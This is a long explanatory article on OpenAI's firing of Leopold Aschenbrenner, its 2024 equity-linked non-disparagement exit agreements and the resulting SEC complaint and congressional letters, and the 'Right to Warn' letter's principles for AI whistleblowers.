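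OpenAI also disliked the way he engaged on policy. It cited conversations with a couple of external researchers, one of them at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project. It also cited a private message he had written to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said that he was discussing this view with many people in the field and thought OpenAI's norms clearly allowed it. He did not say that OpenAI accused him of revealing anything confidential in these conversations. A company may not want its staff to tell think tanks that it will be nationalised, but that is a disagreement about opinions, and it makes leaking seem less likely to be the only reason he was fired.

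OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before his first shares were due to vest. It offered him the equity anyway, worth close to $1 million, if he signed exit papers that would have restricted what he could say. He refused, and later told Patel that "freedom is priceless".

Unlike the departing employees whom OpenAI threatened with the loss of vested equity, Aschenbrenner had none to lose. OpenAI was offering him something he had no right to yet in return for his signature, and he acknowledged that a severance deal might be a different matter. Zvi suspects that the company fired him before his equity began to vest to gain leverage over him. But OpenAI's exit papers at the time also put pressure on people with vested equity, so it would have had much the same leverage a month later, after some of his had vested.

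Turning down that much money shows that Aschenbrenner badly wanted to be able to speak, but it is weaker evidence that what he said was accurate. His essay and his new firm both depended on his talking freely about AI companies, so he also had a lot to lose by staying silent.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024, and Zvi was still waiting for a public answer more than a week after the interview. The company replied in the Times's July report on the breach, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted. Bourgeois, the spokesperson, said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work, including his description of its security and "notably this incident". She said OpenAI had addressed the incident and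 shared it with the board before he joined.

Goldman's (2025) Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, summarises OpenAI's position from earlier news reports. She writes that the company's denial explicitly covers the concerns Aschenbrenner took to the board, and that the company also disputes his account of his departure.

Bourgeois's short statement does not mention the HR warning, the alleged remark about racism, the questions about loyalty or the document. These omissions are weak evidence that Aschenbrenner is right, because companies rarely discuss individual dismissals in public. OpenAI could defend the denial as literally true if it believed that the leak had led to the dismissal and the earlier warning had only affected the punishment. But if someone at OpenAI told Aschenbrenner that he would have kept his job without the memo, the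 denial was at best misleading.

### Which security incident did he mean?

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board "after the breach", and that he had alluded to the breach in a podcast. SecurityWeek repeated the first statement. Morris, in Fortune (2024), went further and wrote that the breach led him to send the memo. Aschenbrenner described a different sequence, in which he wrote the memo, the incident happened a few weeks later, and he then sent the memo to board members.

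| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker gets into OpenAI's messaging systems | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| April 2023 | Executives tell the staff about the breach | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| 2023, after OpenAI had told its board about the breach | Aschenbrenner joins | OpenAI's statement in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| 2023, month unknown | He writes the security memo | Patel |
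| A few weeks after the memo | The "major security incident" happens, and he sends the memo to board members | Patel |
| Soon after that | HR gives him a formal warning | Patel |
| Around September 2023 | He writes the brainstorming document that he later shares with three outsiders | Patel |
| November 2023 | The board removes Altman, and Aschenbrenner does not sign the staff letter | Patel |
| April 2024 | OpenAI questions and fires him | Patel; Goldman |

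If OpenAI is right that Aschenbrenner joined after it had dealt with the 2023 breach, that breach cannot be the incident he described, because he said he wrote his internal memo a few weeks before the incident.

His equity provides a rough check on OpenAI's claim. Technology companies usually set the vesting cliff at one year. If OpenAI did the same, an employee just short of it in April 2024 had started in about April or May 2023. The hacker had broken in by then, and the executives told the staff in April 2023. Patel's remark that the Superalignment team had only just started when Aschenbrenner joined it also points to the spring or summer of 2023. On these dates, he may have arrived within weeks of the announcement, but he could not have written the memo before the break-in.

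According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, an item previously linked from the words "major security incident" was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote identifies neither the item nor the real incident, so it does not by itself rule out the 2023 breach as the one he meant.

The incident and the breach could still be the same event if Aschenbrenner spoke loosely. He may have joined in late spring, written the memo, and only then heard about the breach from a colleague, so it seemed recent to him. But he said the incident "occurred" a few weeks after the memo, and by then the whole staff had been able to hear about the breach at a company meeting.

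The incident was therefore very probably a different one, and no public source says what it was. A second incident is plausible, since Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to California's governor about several security problems at OpenAI besides the breach. If there was one, Bourgeois was answering a claim Aschenbrenner had not made. The Times had linked him to the 2023 breach, and she correctly pointed out that it happened before he joined. Her answer does not settle whether OpenAI had another serious incident later in 2023, or whether he told the board about it. If he did mean the 2023 breach, he got the order of events wrong on a central point, and the rest of his account deserves less trust.

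### Pretext or a genuine breach of policy

Zvi makes the case for pretext most forcefully, while warning that only Aschenbrenner's side was available. He argues that if the account is true and complete, OpenAI went looking for an excuse to fire a whistleblower and found very little. Several details fit this. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the document while going through his files, so something else must have prompted the search. The document was old and contained one arguably confidential line. By his account, a lawyer also asked about loyalty and the government's role in AGI, which was unnecessary if the only aim was to learn who had received the document.

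Revenge for the memo alone does not explain the timing very well. Aschenbrenner wrote the memo in 2023, and OpenAI then promoted him before firing him in April 2024. Altman's return may explain the delay, because Sutskever, who had backed Aschenbrenner, was in a much weaker position after November 2023. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the staff letter that month. But in that case loyalty may have mattered more than security. Aschenbrenner seems to have thought so, at least in part, since the Times reports that he called the dismissal politically motivated. The memo does not easily explain Izmailov's firing either, because no public source connects him to it.

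If OpenAI was instead really looking for a leaker, it would have had a reason to search several people's files, and it might well have fired two of them at once. Even the questions about the board crisis could have been relevant if it suspected someone of talking to reporters, as Gizmodo's version implies. Aschenbrenner admits that he sent the document, and an employer can enforce a confidentiality rule without proving that a disclosure did any damage.

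This explanation does not easily account for the severity of the penalty. OpenAI fired a recently promoted researcher over a document he had shared openly from his work account, and he says others there did the same. The explanation also does not easily account for the charge about policy conversations, which had nothing to do with confidential information unless Aschenbrenner left something out.

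A combination of the two explanations best fits the available evidence. OpenAI may have found a real but minor breach of its rules and punished it much more severely because of the earlier warning. The stated reason would then be true but incomplete, and "pretext" would be a little too strong. Aschenbrenner's own account supports this explanation, although it relies on his memory of what OpenAI told him. If the warning was for informing the board, OpenAI would have fired him partly for using one of the safest channels an employee has.

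Aschenbrenner did not give the month of HR's warning in 2023 or say exactly when he shared the document that year, so it is unclear which came first. The order matters because employers usually increase a penalty when someone has ignored a warning. If he shared the document before the warning, the heavier penalty looks like delayed punishment for the memo. If he shared it afterwards, OpenAI could argue that he habitually decided for himself who should see sensitive material. This argument has a weakness, though, because the board was entitled to see the memo, while the three researchers were outsiders.

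California's whistleblower law probably would not have helped him much unless the weak security broke a law. A later section covers whether the right-to-warn letter's principles would have protected him.

Goldman spoke to more than a dozen people for her October 2025 profile, including friends and former colleagues, but Aschenbrenner declined to comment. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked at OpenAI at the same time, praised him for taking responsibility for a stalled project to watermark ChatGPT's output. Others found him arrogant or abrasive, and one current OpenAI researcher was alarmed by how willing he was to anger senior people. These criticisms fit his own admission that he had "ruffled some feathers", and they make it more plausible that managers wanted him gone for reasons that had little to do with the leak or the memo.

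The profile also contains a more damaging allegation. Several researchers described a holiday party at which Aschenbrenner supposedly told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many graphics processors OpenAI had. Two people told Goldman they had heard him say it. Aschenbrenner's representative called the account "entirely false", and Wang also denied it through a spokesperson. Goldman states that the alleged remark was unrelated to the firing. If he made it, he was less careful in conversation than he says he was with the document, from which he removed a reference to computing capacity.

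Some former colleagues also wondered whether Aschenbrenner had started preparing his essay and hedge fund while still at OpenAI, because he launched both two months after leaving. An employer could object to such preparation, but this is speculation, and he did not list it among the reasons OpenAI gave him for the firing.

OpenAI could resolve most of the dispute by releasing a few records:

- The HR warning would show whether the company disciplined him for going to the board, for the memo's wording, or for something else. Its date would also show whether it came before he shared the document.
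- The dismissal letter, or notes from the meeting, might confirm or contradict the statement that he would otherwise have received only a warning.
- The file that opened the investigation should name the original suspicion. If it was a leak to the press, the search looks much more reasonable than if it was his loyalty.
- The sharing history of the document, the rules in force in 2023 and OpenAI's treatment of other employees who sent drafts to outsiders would show whether it applied one standard to everyone.

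Aschenbrenner may have kept a copy of his memo, but he has not published one. The board members who received it could resolve the conflicting dates more easily, just by saying when it reached them and whether the incident that worried him was the 2023 breach.

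## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC

On 17 May 2024, about a month after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, the news site Vox revealed the exit agreements that the company gave to departing employees. Unlike Aschenbrenner, many of them had vested equity to lose.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract in which a person gives up legal claims against a company. It included a non-disparagement clause that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, according to a Vox article quoted in Willison (2024). Acknowledging that the agreement existed also violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

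In a memo first reported by CNBC, OpenAI later confirmed the link between the clause and the equity, acknowledging that departing staff may have been told to sign the release "in order to retain the Vested Units". Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* reproduces part of the memo.

Employees at startups often receive much of their pay as equity. Those who refused to sign the release could lose most of their savings, while signing had no obvious immediate downside. The secrecy term also kept current staff from learning what they would face when they left. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI was satisfied with the company or had agreed not to criticise it.

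### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. In a statement that Zvi reproduces, he writes that the exit papers and his communications with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

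Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives a figure of about $2 million. The lower figure is better supported because it comes from him, but both are estimates because OpenAI's shares had no public price.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. Zvi cites Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees without charge, as saying that the company restored it. This account and OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Kokotajlo left in April, so the 60 days after his departure ended on 31 May at the earliest, and OpenAI had withdrawn the threat by then. His case shows that an employee had good reason to take the threat seriously,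 but not whether OpenAI would have carried it out.

### The apology and the release emails

Altman apologised in a post the day after the Vox story. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and that the provision should never have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

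Vox soon obtained more documents. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. Chief executives sign many long documents, so Altman may not have read or remembered the provision, but his signature makes his claim of ignorance harder to accept. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, stated in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his involvement in them. Markov may have been biased, since he worked for a competitor and filed the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but lying to a court would have been a serious risk for him.

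OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed the exit agreement. The company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and release former employees from it, except those whose clause also bound OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

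The emails did not all offer the same thing. Zvi collects comments from three recipients:

| Former employee | What the email offered |
|---|---|
| William Saunders | A statement that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement |
| Jeremy Schlatter, who worked there in 2017 | Release from the non-disparagement clause and from a non-solicitation clause, which typically forbids recruiting former colleagues |
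| Beth Barnes, who went on to METR | Release from the same two clauses in her general release, and a statement that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" them in other documents she had signed |

Unlike a release, which ends an obligation, a statement that the company does not intend to enforce a contract leaves the contract in place. The same managers or their successors could later decide to enforce it. A former employee might persuade a judge that OpenAI had given up its rights, or that she had reasonably relied on the email, but she would have to be sued first. For a similar reason, Zvi found the wording less comforting than he would have liked.

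Barnes also pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email from OpenAI was unclear. She was not very worried, since lawyers had told her that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She also thought it would be against OpenAI's interests to sue someone over reasonable criticism about safety.

Schlatter noticed that his email released him from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep that ban secret. He asked the human resources department for permission before saying anything in public, and it agreed. Others may have stayed silent out of similar caution, so their silence is poor evidence that they were still bound.

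Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story, was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the reversal all told her afterwards that they were free, as did many others. OpenAI did not reliably email people who had signed before 2019, but in every case she knew of they could get a release by asking. The main exceptions were mutual agreements, including Sutskever's. A sceptic replied that anyone still bound could not say so. Piper answered that she would probably have heard from such people anonymously, and that breaking the promise would have been unpopular and hard to hide.

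The secrecy mattered most for former employees whose new jobs involved judging AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, counted at least 12 people in AI policy and 6 in safety evaluation who might have been bound by the non-disparagement clause. Several names came off the list when people reported that they had never signed or had been released. One commenter, who had been bound until recently, thought it unfair to accuse anyone of a breach of trust without evidence that the clause had affected their decisions. But such evidence would be very hard to find, because someone who obeys the clause says nothing. Former employees could have avoided the problem by disclosing the agreement before taking such a job, but its terms prohibited them from doing so.

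### Other pressure through equity

OpenAI could also make equity less valuable without cancelling it. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so to sell, employees mostly had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges with investors. In at least two of these offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million and current employees $10 million, according to CNBC reporting quoted by Zvi. A company document also allowed OpenAI to buy back a former employee's interest at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Former employees had told the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when granted, and some asked whether the company could now take them for nothing.

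OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0 and did not expect to change its policy of offering everyone the same sale opportunities at the same price. It did not promise to keep that policy, so a former employee with a million dollars in shares and no permission to sell them might still hesitate to criticise the company.

Jacob Hilton, another former employee, said the contracts people signed when they joined let OpenAI take vested equity from anyone it fired for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. An employee who disclosed a danger could have lost years of pay along with the job. Hilton credited the company with withdrawing that term as well.

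### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic acknowledged that it had also used non-disparagement clauses, though unlike OpenAI it never tied them to vested equity. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his LessWrong posts, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company included the clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

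Offering severance pay in return for silence is less coercive than threatening to take away vested shares, but it may limit what the public hears about as much.

McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that at least one agreement had clearly forbidden signers to mention the clause. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic employee, confirmed that he had been bound by one until the company released him from it entirely. It is not known how many people signed such agreements.

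### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, says in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that they wanted the agency to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct the agreements might have hidden. On 1 July his firm followed up with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler.

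The complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule. Unlike the SEC's rule on cyberattacks, the rule covers private companies as well as listed ones.

The letter to Gensler alleged four kinds of violation:

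- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the agreements that contained these unlawful terms.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The lawyers told Gensler that they had given the SEC's whistleblower office "significant documentation", according to Legal Dive. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

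The removal did not resolve the complaint, which concerned the earlier agreements. OpenAI's statement that it had never cancelled equity did not resolve it either, because a contract can discourage reporting even if the company never enforces it. The letter cited the SEC's first such case, in 2015, when the agency penalised the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording. A whistleblower policy is some defence, but an employee who had signed a contract requiring the company's consent might not have trusted a policy that seemed to contradict it.

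Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have helped only some of the people who wanted to speak. The rule protects reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law, not interviews with newspapers. A researcher who thought a model was dangerous would have had to connect the danger to securities law, for example by arguing that OpenAI had misled its investors about it.

As of late 2026, the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not show whether it opened one.

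### Letters from Congress

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other term that could punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. Kohn thought these requests were "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' effect on the company's culture, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

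Kwon replied on 31 July. NDTV (2024) reports that he promised not to enforce the clauses against current or former employees except where they were mutual. He also told the senators that OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline in March and that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency.

Senator Grassley wrote the next day to request the revised contracts and a list of any SEC investigations of OpenAI since 2023. Grassley (2024) also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. The answer could have shown whether the consent requirement had blocked anyone. His staff had asked for the company's agreements in July but had not received them, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

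Altman posted that day that in May OpenAI had "voided" the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used. Bourgeois, the spokesperson, also said the company had voided the terms for all current and former employees. A void clause binds nobody, so these statements gave a stronger assurance than some of the May emails and a broader one than Kwon's letter, which kept the exception for mutual agreements.

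In another U.S. Senate (2024) letter, dated 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment or severance contract. This mattered because a promise in the handbook would do little if a signed contract overrode it. They also requested copies of the messages that OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July, and asked how many hotline reports had reached the board and whether anyone had been punished for making one. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year.

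### What former employees still could not say

After OpenAI ended the non-disparagement clauses, former employees could criticise it using public facts, but their confidentiality agreements still covered what they had seen at work. Kokotajlo, who never signed the exit papers, wrote that he was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he joined.

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how non-disparagement clauses differ from confidentiality agreements. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety testing into a week, while the company said it "didn't cut corners". A former employee not bound by a non-disparagement clause could read that article and call the testing inadequate. But if she had worked on the tests, her confidentiality agreement could still have stopped her from saying what the tests left out, information that would have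 been much more useful to the public.

Barnes wrote in 2024 that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people, and that confidentiality agreements were one of the biggest reasons. She could not recall the risk of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions, but she did want a reputation for keeping agreements so that companies would trust her with confidential information.

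Barnes also described informal pressure. A company might become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still worked there. Some researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts. Barnes may have felt these pressures more than most former employees because METR depends on companies for access to their models. Changing OpenAI's exit papers would not have removed these pressures.

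Barnes wanted clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when a report requires disclosing confidential information. She also liked a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for companies to mark certain public statements that their staff could correct anonymously. For example, if a company promised to stop development at some level of danger until it had adequate safeguards, an employee who knew the promise was hollow could add a note that the company would have to display beside the promise.

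## The right-to-warn letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, 18 days after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the letter they criticised no company by name and alleged no specific wrongdoing. They argued that AI staff know about risks the public cannot see, that contracts and fear of retaliation stop them from speaking, and that companies should commit to four principles to change this.

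### Who signed

Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. Seven gave their names:

- Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, who had all left OpenAI
- Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind
- Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic

The six anonymous signers were four current OpenAI employees and two former ones. Nobody still at OpenAI signed by name. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that, according to Kokotajlo, the current employees feared retaliation. Their anonymity is evidence of that fear, but not that OpenAI would have punished them. It also means readers cannot tell how senior they were or what they had seen. Zvi adds that the signers were a small percentage of OpenAI's current and former staff.

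The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all well known in their field, endorsed the letter. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, called it "quite brave and effective" in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024), and said that OpenAI could not keep telling governments to trust its expertise. The endorsements added scientific credibility to the signers' inside knowledge.

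Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders with concerns, traces the letter's origin to Kokotajlo's online posts about leaving OpenAI and refusing to sign its exit papers. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* says little is public about how the signatories came together after that. The resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in May also encouraged former employees to speak out, though neither signed the letter.

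Some signers had no grievance. Ziegler, who left OpenAI in 2021, had never been afraid to speak up inside the company. He told the Associated Press that he now worried about commercial pressure on the whole industry and was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" (O'Brien, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*). Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build artificial general intelligence had to earn public trust, and that a protected right to blow the whistle was a first step. He also wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

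### The argument

The signers' case has six premises and a conclusion:

1. AI could bring great benefits but also serious harm, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that might end in human extinction.
2. Scientists, policymakers and the public could help to reduce these risks.
3. Companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work, and how likely different kinds of harm are.
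4. They have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society.
5. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, which special forms of corporate governance cannot outweigh, so nobody can count on all of them to share the information voluntarily.
6. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold companies to account, but confidentiality agreements, gaps in whistleblower law and fear of retaliation keep them quiet.

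Companies should therefore promise to let employees raise concerns and not to punish them for it.

The letter's claim about weak obligations was accurate for the United States at the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to tell the Department of Commerce about their development and safety-testing plans, but according to TIME, nobody had to make those disclosures public.

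The remark about corporate governance seems aimed mainly at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's "small number of formal safety processes". The Washington Post quoted her in its report on the letter. If she was right, even the directors did not know how well those processes worked. Wainwright said when he left OpenAI that his faith in its nonprofit structure had "significantly waned".

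In posts that Zvi reproduces, Hilton explained a step in the argument that the letter covers only briefly. He wrote that AI companies reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, which outsiders have no good way to check. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous abilities in new models, was thorough and well written. But the team applying it might get too little time to do so properly, and an employee who noticed this could turn only to the company. The Washington Post later reported this kind of time pressure during GPT-4o's testing.

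The letter's argument applies to any serious harm that a company knows more about than the public does, not only to doomsday scenarios. Some signers had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday stories about AI, but Ziegler told O'Brien that the group was also worried about fairness, misuse, lost jobs and manipulation. Hilton hoped for support from researchers who study present-day harms.

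Someone who accepts all six premises could still doubt that employees should take their concerns to the public, since a regulator might be safer. The signers addressed this objection by treating different kinds of information differently. Saunders explained the distinctions in a commentary on the letter, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The table shows how he interpreted the first three principles.

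| Principle | Information an employee could share | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on criticism | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. Anonymous process | Confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| 3. Open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Any of those recipients, or the public |

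### Principle 1: no ban on criticism

Companies would promise not to "enter into or enforce" any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns. The promise would cover both future contracts and those already signed. Companies would also promise not to retaliate against such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".

"Hindering" is broader than cancelling. Excluding a critic from OpenAI's tender offers, for example, would hinder her benefit even if she kept every share. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it would exclude critics this way.

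This part of the principle covers only what has vested, so it would not have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had no vested shares when OpenAI fired him. It also does not stop a company from firing a critic and leaving her shares alone. But the ban on the agreements themselves would prevent a company from offering severance pay or unvested shares in return for silence about risks.

The principle in the published letter protects only criticism about risk. Saunders quotes a version without that limit, which would protect any criticism of the company. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. Under that definition, a former employee who accused the chief executive of misleading the board might not be protected unless she could connect the deception to an AI system. A company could also keep a general non-disparagement clause with an exception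 for risk, leaving former employees to guess which complaints the exception covered.

OpenAI had already conceded much of this principle in May, when it began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement clauses. The principle was also the easiest for companies to accept, since it left their confidentiality agreements intact.

### Principle 2: an anonymous process

Under the letter's proposal, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". Saunders wanted outsiders to receive these reports at the same time as the company, so that executives could not suppress them and someone without a conflict of interest could judge them.

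The letter does not define "verifiably anonymous", but "verifiably" suggests that an employee, or an expert she trusts, should be able to check that the company cannot trace her. Callers to an ordinary hotline have to take this on trust. An outside body would probably have to run the system, because a company controls its own phones, laptops and network records. Staff would need to reach it from their own devices, and independent specialists would need to confirm that it stored nothing identifying the sender. The recipients would also need a way to ask her questions without learning her name, such as a numbered mailbox.

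The directors would also want to know that the report came from an employee and not from a rival or a prankster. Group signatures, a cryptographic method, partly solve this by letting someone prove that she belongs to a group without revealing which member she is. But if only six people have seen a test result, anyone who reads a report about it knows the source is probably one of those six, however good the software is. Companies that restrict information to protect it from spies make such groups smaller. An outside organisation could remove revealing details before passing on a report, but the directors would then have less information for their investigation.

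Saunders's example of a bad system is a whistleblower phone line to a single director, who can identify the caller and may want to keep an embarrassing problem quiet. In his example of a good system, an anonymous report goes at the same time to every director, to an official at any relevant regulator, such as the Federal Trade Commission, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory powers.

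That government expert is Saunders's example of the "independent organization". The British and American governments had both set up AI safety institutes by June 2024, and these roughly fit his description. A nonprofit such as METR would have the expertise, but its dependence on AI companies could make it reluctant to criticise them. Saunders thought the organisation should have no incentive to play down problems and a duty to protect what it learned. Ideally, it would be credible enough to be believed if it announced, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns about a company and thought the company was acting irresponsibly.

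Neither Saunders nor the letter specifies who would choose the organisation. If the company chose, it could pick a friendly one. If each employee chose, the company could not be sure that the recipient would keep its secrets. A list agreed in advance by the company and its staff might avoid both problems.

### Principle 3: open criticism

Companies would promise to "support a culture of open criticism", which is hard to measure. Saunders imagines a company that encourages its staff to post every month about their safety work, "warts and all". If it quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, outsiders will see only positive posts and may conclude that all is well. The reprimanded employees would know better but might be afraid to say so.

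Companies would also promise to "allow" employees to raise risk-related concerns about their technologies with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation. The letter uses "or" here, rather than the "and" in the anonymous process, so an employee could go directly to the public without trying her managers first.

Zvi thought the first three principles should be "entirely uncontroversial", although he doubted that companies would manage the third. Saunders, however, reads the third principle as a large change to a company's rules, because it would let employees publish some confidential information. His example is a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Revealing this would not help a rival build anything, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement forbids it because the information isn't public.

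The permission applies only "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". Saunders defines trade secrets narrowly, as information about how a system works that another organisation could use to replicate it and so weaken the company's competitive advantage. The letter does not define the term, and a company would probably prefer the broader legal definition, which could cover even an unpublished test result.

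Suppose an employee wants to say that an unreleased model helped testers plan a cyberattack. The company could object that the result would show competitors what its next model can do, and that her description would reveal a valuable testing method. If she quotes an internal report, the company could also claim copyright. If it applied the exception to all of this information, she could share only public facts and opinions, which the ban on non-disparagement clauses already lets her do.

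The letter needed some exception for trade secrets, because an engineer can reveal a valuable method in a few sentences. The phrase "appropriately protected" also allows a compromise, in which the employee could tell the public that the model had failed a test and that the company planned to release it anyway, but give the method only to a regulator. For this to work, someone other than the company would have to settle disputes over what counts as a trade secret. The independent organisation could do so, but the letter does not give it that job.

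Under the fourth principle, companies would promise not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, or while no adequate process exists.

### Promises instead of a statute

The signers asked companies to make voluntary commitments. They did not propose a statute or set a deadline or a penalty for breaking the commitments. They also did not ask anyone to stop training models or to publish test results.

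Relying on voluntary commitments is hard to reconcile with the letter's argument. If companies have strong financial reasons not to share information voluntarily, they have similar reasons not to let their employees share it. But a promise about how a company treats its staff is easier to check than a promise to be open, because the people it protects will know when the company breaks it. Saunders similarly wrote that employees and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly respecting the principles. Companies could also adopt the principles within weeks, whereas a law might take years.

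"These are principles, not laws," he wrote, adding that they showed the direction the group wanted laws and company policies to take. Kokotajlo went further in his interview with Roose, calling for a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" to take charge of AI development. Legislators later took up parts of the letter.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI did not say whether it accepted any of the principles. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and civil society. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* adds that staff could raise concerns at regular question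 sessions with the board and at leaders' office hours.

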